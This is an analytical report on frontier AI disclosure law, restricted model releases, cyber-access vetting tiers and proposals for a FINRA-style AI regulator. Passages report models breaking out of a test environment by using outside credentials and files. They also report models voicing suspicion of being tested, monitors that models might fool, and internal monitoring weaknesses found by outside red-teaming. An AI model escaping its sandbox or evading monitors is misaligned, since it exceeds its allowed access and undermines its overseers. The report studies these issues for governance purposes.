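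The final Act, adopted in 2024, therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because capabilities are difficult to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The American states' threshold is ten times higher and comes from an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). The 30,000 chips would pass the European threshold in under ten days.

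A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its number of users and its impact on the market. That impact is presumed to be high if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which for a large training run can be months before any release.

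The Act does not apply to models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The outside laboratory's tests probably fall within this second exclusion. If any of the forty drug companies are in Europe, selling them the model puts it on the market, because the Act covers any commercial supply for use there, paid or free, however few the customers.

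Europe's research exclusion is as narrow as the Swiss rule for utility tokens, because research must be the release's "sole" purpose. California's looser exemption requires only that the exempt purpose be "primary". A release that was 70% evaluation and 30% ordinary use could therefore avoid SB 53's transparency report but would not qualify for Europe's exclusion.

### Who receives the European documents

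Under the AI Act, most of the information goes to officials and business customers. The developer must keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training and energy use, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also give firms that build the model into their own products a separate account of what the model can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Developers of open models need not prepare the first two documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

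If it does, the developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Developers who follow a voluntary code of practice, which is one way to comply, send the office a detailed safety report on each model. They publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments but nothing about training data. Under the EU's AI Act, the training data summary is public but most of the risk assessment is not. California's approach serves bystanders better, because a catastrophe would hurt them and they have no contract through which to ask questions. The European approach may produce franker risk assessments, because a developer can tell a regulator about a weakness without revealing it to people who would exploit it.

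Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a study of what AI companies publish, that the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the penalties for breaching them a year later. They agree that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers.

### The federal government

At the federal level, an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview of frontier models. Developers can legally decline, so the order does not set a disclosure threshold as the state statutes do. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

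### The triggers compared

| Law | Purpose | Audience | Size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No transparency report for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Any third party counts | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | No legal test; large developers set their own thresholds |
| New York, RAISE Act | As California; also exempts academic research at the state's universities | Any third party counts | As California | As California |
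| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California; the engrossed bill also left out access for research on the model | Any third party counts | As California | As California |
| EU, high-risk systems | Intended use on a legal list | No exemption for professional users | None | None |
| EU, general-purpose models | Excludes pure scientific research and most work before market placement | Any commercial supply counts | Extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | High-impact capabilities |

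Whether a release requires disclosure depends mainly on the amount of computing used to train the model, which serves as a proxy for capability. A developer can estimate that amount before training starts, but it learns what the model can do only by building and testing it. The proxy is rough because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing, and a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are no longer at the frontier.

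By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. At present, outsiders mostly can't verify it. Wan and colleagues found that only two of 13 companies, IBM and the business software firm Writer, disclosed how much computing their final training run had used. The models that outsiders estimate used the most computing came from the most secretive developers.

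### What companies publish unforced

The index gives a fair picture of voluntary disclosure, because Wan and colleagues collected their data before SB 53 was in force and before Europe's penalties applied. It scores each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each question on which the company discloses enough. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

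The researchers invited 23 companies to submit reports. Seven did, down from 14 the year before. The researchers compiled reports for another six, with help from an AI agent that searched for public documents. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average by almost ten points. The index therefore partly measures how companies respond to researchers' requests.

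The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, 66. Among the best-known developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The previous year's average was 58, but the drop overstates the change because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made others stricter and scored a different set of companies. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

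The leaders are also not the main targets of the state laws. IBM put the cost of its model's final pre-training run at $2 million, a tiny fraction of what a run of 10^26 operations would cost. A company with a modest model and cautious corporate customers has less to lose by being open about it.

A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average of those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so wants to know more about it. That fits the unravelling argument's prediction about professional buyers. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

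Unravelling works much less well for risk. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, which help to sell the models. Only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Customers may not penalise a company for silence about dangers that would mostly affect other people, so the company gains little by disclosing them, and Wan and colleagues note that reporting risks could invite lawsuits. These gaps are the best argument for the summaries that SB 53 now requires, although a summary can satisfy the law without giving outsiders enough detail to repeat the tests.

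Companies also disclosed little about who gets early access. Seven described the stages of a model's release, but only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone specialised access and roughly how many users in universities, industry, charities and government had it.

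## How have frontier models been released to restricted groups?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released some of their most capable models only to organisations they had chosen or checked. None of the disclosure laws requires such a restriction. The companies set most of the conditions themselves, mainly because they feared that the models would help people break into computer systems.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

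On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

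Anthropic restricted access because it believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Knowing about such flaws helps whoever learns of them first, so Anthropic wanted to give maintainers of widely used software a head start.

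Partners were to use the model for defensive work and, as far as they could, share what they learned with each other. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The programme was therefore a commercial release as well as a trial, which matters under California's exception for evaluation.

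Anthropic published a system card for the model, although the public could not use the model itself. It also described some of the flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the details have not changed since April. Anthropic promised a public report on the project within 90 days.

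By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications companies among them, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access.

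The number of flaws is a good reason to give defenders early access, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security bodies concluded that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

### One model, two names

At the time of that expansion, Anthropic still said its safeguards were too weak for a public release of Mythos-class models. Later in June, it released one publicly with new safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base. Fable 5 was released for general use with conservative restrictions, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners without the restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity.

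Anthropic has kept the arrangement since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same division for version 5.1 in September, with Mythos limited to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone for version 5.2, in November.

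The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Fable 5.2 they block most biology research tasks and requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or to test a system by breaking into it. An older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers these requests instead. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks is not enough to confirm this, because a classifier that missed more dangerous requests would also block less.

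For most purposes the public therefore gets nearly the same model as the vetted users. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and the gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. One system card covers both models, so the public also learns about the restricted version, including some unflattering results. In a deliberately weakened test environment, where most of the roughly 1,800 tasks were impossible without breaking out, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Compared with other recent Claude models, both new models also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

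Results on the same page show a weakness in restricting models by name. Anthropic asked its models to rediscover 1,829 known software flaws. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted partners could use, found 78.3% of them. Opus 5.5, which was on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Within weeks, a model that anyone could buy had the ability that had justified restricting Mythos, and its safeguards were the only barrier to using it. In October Anthropic brought Mythos into a vetting programme that already covered the safeguards on several Opus and Sonnet models.

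### Who gets the safeguards relaxed

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for applicants, describes three tiers. Each includes Mythos and recent Opus and Sonnet models, and higher tiers have fewer blocks.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
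| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual proves her identity with a government photo card and perhaps a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence of competence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw. A small firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can produce a recent report or client reference. A firm founded eight months ago would fail that test, though it might still get Defense Access. It could apply for Red Team Access at once if one of its founders had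 just found a flaw and the firm had been credited in its own name.

Anthropic checks these credentials itself, but it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. It relies more on trust for applicants' internal security, where they attest to measures such as background checks on staff. Limits on user numbers are easier to enforce. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform has more users than its tier permits, all of them lose the special access until it removes the extra ones.

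Users must accept terms that ban uses such as extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days to look for misuse. Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission, and the clients usually receive a finished report without sending the model instructions or seeing its raw answers. This stops an approved user from passing the access on, a problem that also arises in private share sales.

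Anthropic could refuse access to a highly skilled testing firm because of its country or its clients. The October edition of the company's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives reasons for refusal, including the legal environment where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A refused applicant can try again after seven days. If Anthropic later sees activity that breaks its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

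Companies outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security if they are on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Claude Security scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. Because the product limits what customers can do with the model, Anthropic needs to know less about who they are.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks. The company later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that reviewers weigh the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor favours someone who maintains free software used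 by thousands of companies over an equally honest person protecting one shop.

Applicants must describe their professional use of the models and accept special terms. OpenAI says in the application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI gave an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the American and British government AI institutes so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

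In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship general model. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two months later it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for cybersecurity work. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers got it at first, because of concerns that in the wrong hands it could greatly increase cyberattacks.

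Those customers belonged to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for authorised break-in tests and exploit writing. They also needed a further approval for this model, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). Their organisations must use a single central login and require a second proof of identity. The public can read a system card, which OpenAI linked from its launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

OpenAI widens access in steps. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, citing Channel NewsAsia, reports that on the day GPT-6 Cyber launched, OpenAI opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all Daybreak Red customers and planned to give them the new model over the following weeks. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. It reported using the model to produce working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, which runs most servers.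 It sent the maintainers details of 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

Outsiders learn less from a timetable than from a test. If OpenAI opens a model to more customers after three weeks without known trouble, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was safe or whether nobody noticed the misuse.

### When the government intervened

After the June launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both models became unavailable for a time. In notices to customers, Anthropic linked the Mythos interruption to export controls, the laws that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. After receiving US government approval, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5 also returned.

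Unlike the previews in the executive order of 2 June, export controls are compulsory. But developers seem to have had no published threshold showing which abilities would lead officials to stop a release, or what evidence would persuade them to let it resume. By contrast, when the SEC suspends a registration statement, it must point to a false or missing statement, which the issuer can then correct. Anthropic had already decided that Fable's safeguards were good enough for the general public when the release was interrupted, so a developer's judgement may not be final. Customers who had built products on Fable had little to consult beforehand to see whether they might lose access.

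### Schemes for deciding who gets what

Researchers had seen the need for clearer rules before any of these releases. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) divided access into which aspects of a model a developer shares (such as its weights or training data), in which style (such as chatting with it or modifying it), and with which groups. They argued that debates about "open" and "closed" models hide these choices. They also worried that too little access could delay safety research and concentrate power. They cited speakers of less common languages, who may need to retrain a model before it serves them well.

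A companion paper, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024), turned this into a procedure. Each developer would publish a Responsible Access Policy and use an Access Assessment Matrix, which pairs each style of access with each group of users. A developer might let the public chat with a model, allow trusted researchers to fine-tune it through a controlled service, and give a government safety institute its weights. With four styles and five groups, it would judge twenty combinations, estimating for each what the group could do with that access, given its skill, time and resources. It would also commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

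Kembery and Reed complained that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining who counted as trusted. Anthropic's guide now specifies who qualifies, in some detail, for its own models. Neither company's programme goes as far on advance commitments. The matrix also only organises judgements, so someone still has to estimate how much more harm a stranger could do with fine-tuning than with chat, and in 2024 Kembery and Reed found little evidence on such questions.

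Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal from September 2026, would take the decision away from developers. An independent body would place each system in one of three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** would consist of deliberately limited systems that anyone could use anonymously or download.
- **AI for Exploration** would serve research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability.
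- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** would be open only to vetted organisations with approved purposes, and nobody could download the weights.

The body would rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest tier indicated by any of these would apply, and Toh and Jain state that a system's purpose cannot lower the tier set by its capability. A homework tutor built on a frontier model would therefore be in the third tier because of its capability, even though its educational purpose alone would put it in the first.

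The rule stops a developer from avoiding controls by giving its model a harmless description, but it seems too strict. Fable 5.2 is at the frontier in most respects, and its safeguards would affect the conditions of access within a tier more than which tier it is placed in. Read literally, the proposal would take the model away from ordinary users because of abilities that the public version mostly blocks. Toh and Jain's argument about weights is stronger. They cite research in which a team removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model, for less than $200 of computing. By contrast, a company that hosts a model can cut off a user who misuses it.

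### Models that only staff can use

A developer's own employees usually get a model before any outside group does. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic staff were already using Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. Staff reported that it made them four times as productive on average.

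Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the work a model does, such as writing training code, producing training data or evaluating other models. Other researchers usually define it as access for the developer alone. Under that definition, a model would no longer be internally deployed once its first customer got access, even if it still wrote code for its successor. Using a model for such work is risky because a faulty or compromised model could introduce weaknesses into software or corrupt the next model's training data. A few insiders could also misuse a powerful system without anyone outside knowing.

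California already requires large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use, but not in any set form. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to those on sale, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's computing for running models goes to them.
- **Use:** what tasks they do, whether they run for minutes or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
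- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

Developers would update the test scores after each major internal change and at least every 90 days. They could publish summaries and give the sensitive details to auditors or regulators in confidence. A rival that learned how much computing a company had moved to internal research might speed up its own research, and details of the monitoring could help an attacker avoid it. Outsiders who do see such details can help find weaknesses. A researcher from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new ones.

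Even if no details leaked, developers would still risk a regulator objecting to what it learned. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers benefit from discovering a dangerous practice before it causes an accident. This is convincing when the practice is a mistake, such as relying on a monitor that a model can fool, but less so when the company gains from it, for instance by letting a model change the training process without waiting for a human reviewer.

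## What have people proposed to borrow from securities regulation for frontier AI?

After the US government interrupted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks to restore them, with no established procedure. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), OpenAI hoped to avoid the same trouble and first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. By the end of July, several people had proposed a permanent body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Others had already suggested using companies' reports to the SEC to learn about AI risks, or regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating each model.

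### A watchdog that the industry pays for

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can expel them. Brokers fund it and in practice have to belong to it. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them, and hears appeals against FINRA's decisions. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, when it wanted industry expertise and quick rule-making.

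Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

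Developers would give the body their models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. At first, developers would take part voluntarily. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis gives no date for that change and does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. He told Axios he wanted the body running by the end of 2026.

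This threshold measures capability directly, unlike the state laws' computing thresholds. A developer could not be sure before training whether a model would qualify, but that matters less here because the duty begins only when there is a finished model to test.

The plan borrows FINRA's structure but not the Securities Act's reliance on disclosure. It would eventually become merit regulation, because a developer could not release a model that failed the tests. The public might not learn much from those tests. Hassabis would encourage developers to publish model cards (much the same as system cards), but he does not propose requiring them or having the body publish its results.

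He also leaves open what counts as a release. If the 30 days are counted back from general availability, Anthropic could have given Mythos Preview to more than fifty organisations without any review. Thomas would close this gap by testing even models that only a developer's own staff use.

### The Treasury's plan and the voluntary accord

A few days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would answer to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not make clear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

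The SEC has more experience supervising such bodies than any other agency. But Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances needed to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He would build the supervising agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that already evaluates models.

It is unclear what happened to the plan, and the administration's public measures have been looser. Semafor reports that officials met the August deadline for finishing the voluntary review framework required by the June order, but would not say whether they would publish it. In September six companies signed an accord that Trump called morally binding. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that they promised to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls, work with independent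 auditors and set up a supervisory committee. Trump then created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the SEC when it sued Telegram.

The task force met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and a committee of its board should meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether it has complied. None of these steps lets an outsider delay a release or requires a company to publish anything about a particular model.

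### Who pays the examiner

An examiner that depends on the industry for money may be reluctant to fail anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the proposal with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage bonds they issued and could go to another agency if they disliked the result. Many bonds with top ratings later failed.

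FINRA's main protection against capture is its board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. That may not be enough, because the public governors can develop conflicts of interest too. The Council's contributors therefore propose that only neutral funders pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment.

Thomas would keep industry funding but collect it through a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its share. He would also keep a majority of independent governors, and each new one would need support from both the industry governors and the existing independents.

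The comparison with credit ratings is strongest where a developer can choose its examiner. A single body that every developer must use cannot lose customers by being strict. The auditors in the White House accord look more like the rating agencies, since each company hires its own.

A monopoly can still favour large companies in other ways. Established developers might support expensive rules that keep newcomers out, or define the frontier to suit themselves. Thomas therefore proposes that the supervising agency set the membership threshold, starting at 10^26 training operations and later moving to a test of capability. It may be harder to prevent companies from poaching the staff who examine them, since he puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year.

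### The power to shut a developer out

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about what such a body could do to a company. Expulsion from FINRA usually ends a brokerage's business. If an AI developer needed a certificate from a private organisation to release a model, a refusal could make years of work and billions of dollars of spending worthless.

Courts have begun to limit this power in finance. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Constitution generally lets private bodies help with regulation only if public officials have final authority. But reviews and appeals bring back the delays that a private body is supposed to avoid.

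Cato argues that securities regulation has already moved from self-regulation toward government control. In the 1930s the stock exchanges largely governed themselves, and the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, described government power as a shotgun kept "behind the door". In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. An AI body with a broad mandate would probably come under similar control.

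Cato would instead charter several private bodies, each covering one kind of risk and overseen by an agency that already knows the field. The body for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and the one for biology to the health department. The bodies could write standards and run tests. Either only government could impose fines or block a release, or the bodies' decisions would take effect only after prompt official review. This arrangement would help a company whose model is built for one purpose, but a frontier model can do almost everything, so its developer would need to satisfy all of the bodies.

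Thomas proposes to make expulsion and formal hearings rare. A developer that disputed a finding would first enter a settlement process. If that failed, it could appeal to the board, then the agency, then a federal court. The agency would normally handle the heaviest penalties itself. This addresses the worry about fairness better than the worry about delay, because a frontier model may be out of date before the last appeal. Cato suggests fixed deadlines, and perhaps letting the developer release the model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Releasing the model during an appeal could work if it stays on the developer's own servers, but not if its weights are published, because nobody can recall them if the appeal fails.

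Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, raises the most sweeping objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. He thinks FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Appointments Clause lets people exercise real executive power only if they took office in one of the ways it sets out, such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but they did not take office in any of these ways. The foundation has made this argument in a friend-of-the-court brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

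To address a different constitutional objection, that Congress may not hand law-making to private parties, Thomas would require the agency to approve every rule. But his design seems especially vulnerable to Morgan's argument because the president could not remove the board, which Thomas considers an advantage. Only the board could dismiss its own members, and the agency could veto new ones but would not have to confirm them. Leaving coercion to the government, as Cato suggests, would meet much of Morgan's objection, and Hassabis's voluntary first stage avoids most of it, because in either case the private body could not block a release by itself.

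Even a fair and lawful examiner might be able to tell the public little. The Council's contributors point out that FINRA inspections have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but tests of frontier models soon would. Foreign spies would also want the examiner's information. Officials might therefore classify the findings that matter most to bystanders. There is also no settled way to measure these risks, and a model can change after it has passed.

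### What investors learn about AI risks

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, October 2025) proposes using the disclosure system that already applies to listed American companies. These companies file an annual report on Form 10-K and, when something important happens, a short notice on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. Much of what they must disclose depends on whether a fact is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably think it important. To decide this, courts weigh how likely an event is against how large its effects would be.

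Since 2023, companies have had to report material cyberattacks on Form 8-K and describe each year how they manage such risks. Strauss and colleagues propose similar rules for AI. Companies would report incidents such as a model mispricing loans, a long outage, or suddenly losing access to another company's model that a product depends on. A new section of the annual report would cover who oversees AI, how the company tests it and which suppliers it relies on. Companies would have to report a change to a model only if it meaningfully affected the business.

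To find out what companies already disclose, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. A small language model labelled the filings that had enough text as positive (4,952), negative (1,367) or neutral (1,121). Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet made only 9 to 14 filings each, so the researchers think an annual requirement would reveal more about the largest companies.

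The figures show that companies mostly use these notices to announce good news about AI. They do not show how much bad news companies left out, because nobody has a list of the incidents that companies should have reported. Strauss and colleagues also do not compare these notices with notices on other subjects, which might be just as positive.

A more basic limit is that the materiality test counts only harm to investors. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would cost other people $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion. The worse the accident, the smaller the fraction of the harm that shareholders have reason to consider. A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell released in October 2026 would also require developers to disclose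 "material" safety risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Its standards concern catastrophic harm, so "material" there presumably refers to danger to the public.

Private companies do not file these reports. Strauss and colleagues blame the higher shareholder limits that Congress set in 2012. They would count each investor in a pooled fund separately, and require a company to start reporting once it had raised perhaps $1 billion privately or had 250 shareholders.

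### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic started the process without any such change in the law. It announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement, and it filed one publicly in late October. The public filing is 335 pages long, and 93 of those pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Outsiders can learn a great deal about Anthropic from its IPO filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company had $16.3 billion of revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator thezvi explains that most of the loss came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, because the company had become more valuable. Anthropic also disclosed that it had agreed to spend at least $110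 billion with Amazon by 2036, and that special shares give its founders lasting control.

According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic admits in the risk section that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to spot abilities it should restrict. It also checks customers' identities differently depending on how they reach its models, which a bystander would want to know because the company relies on vetting.

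Still, a list of dangers doesn't show how likely each one is. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, partly because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, thinks Anthropic warned its investors with unusual zeal, while thezvi thinks it played down the danger to sound like a normal business.

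Chakravorti complains that the filing treats harm to other people as a cost to Anthropic. He proposes that the company publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering matters such as who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. To show what is missing, he compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he built with Oxfam. Some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm, have little to do with Anthropic, so their omission is unsurprising. He makes a stronger point when he notes that Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills.

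A prospectus also describes a company at one moment, while its models keep changing. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, within weeks of filing. To learn how often Mythos 5.2 broke out of its test environment, people had to read the system card. Schedule A has no item for a model's test results, and an investor could reasonably care more about the price of computing.

The prospectus has much stronger legal force than a system card, because section 11 would cover a material falsehood in it about a model's safeguards. But someone the model injured could not use that section unless they also owned shares.

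### Regulating the company instead of the model

Third, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that whether the rules apply should depend on a feature of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research, rather than a feature of a model or its use. Financial law often works this way, because banks and insurers change their products faster than officials can write rules for each one.

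Their main objection is that the computing threshold is based on training, so it misses ability that comes from computing done later. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, though its training had almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

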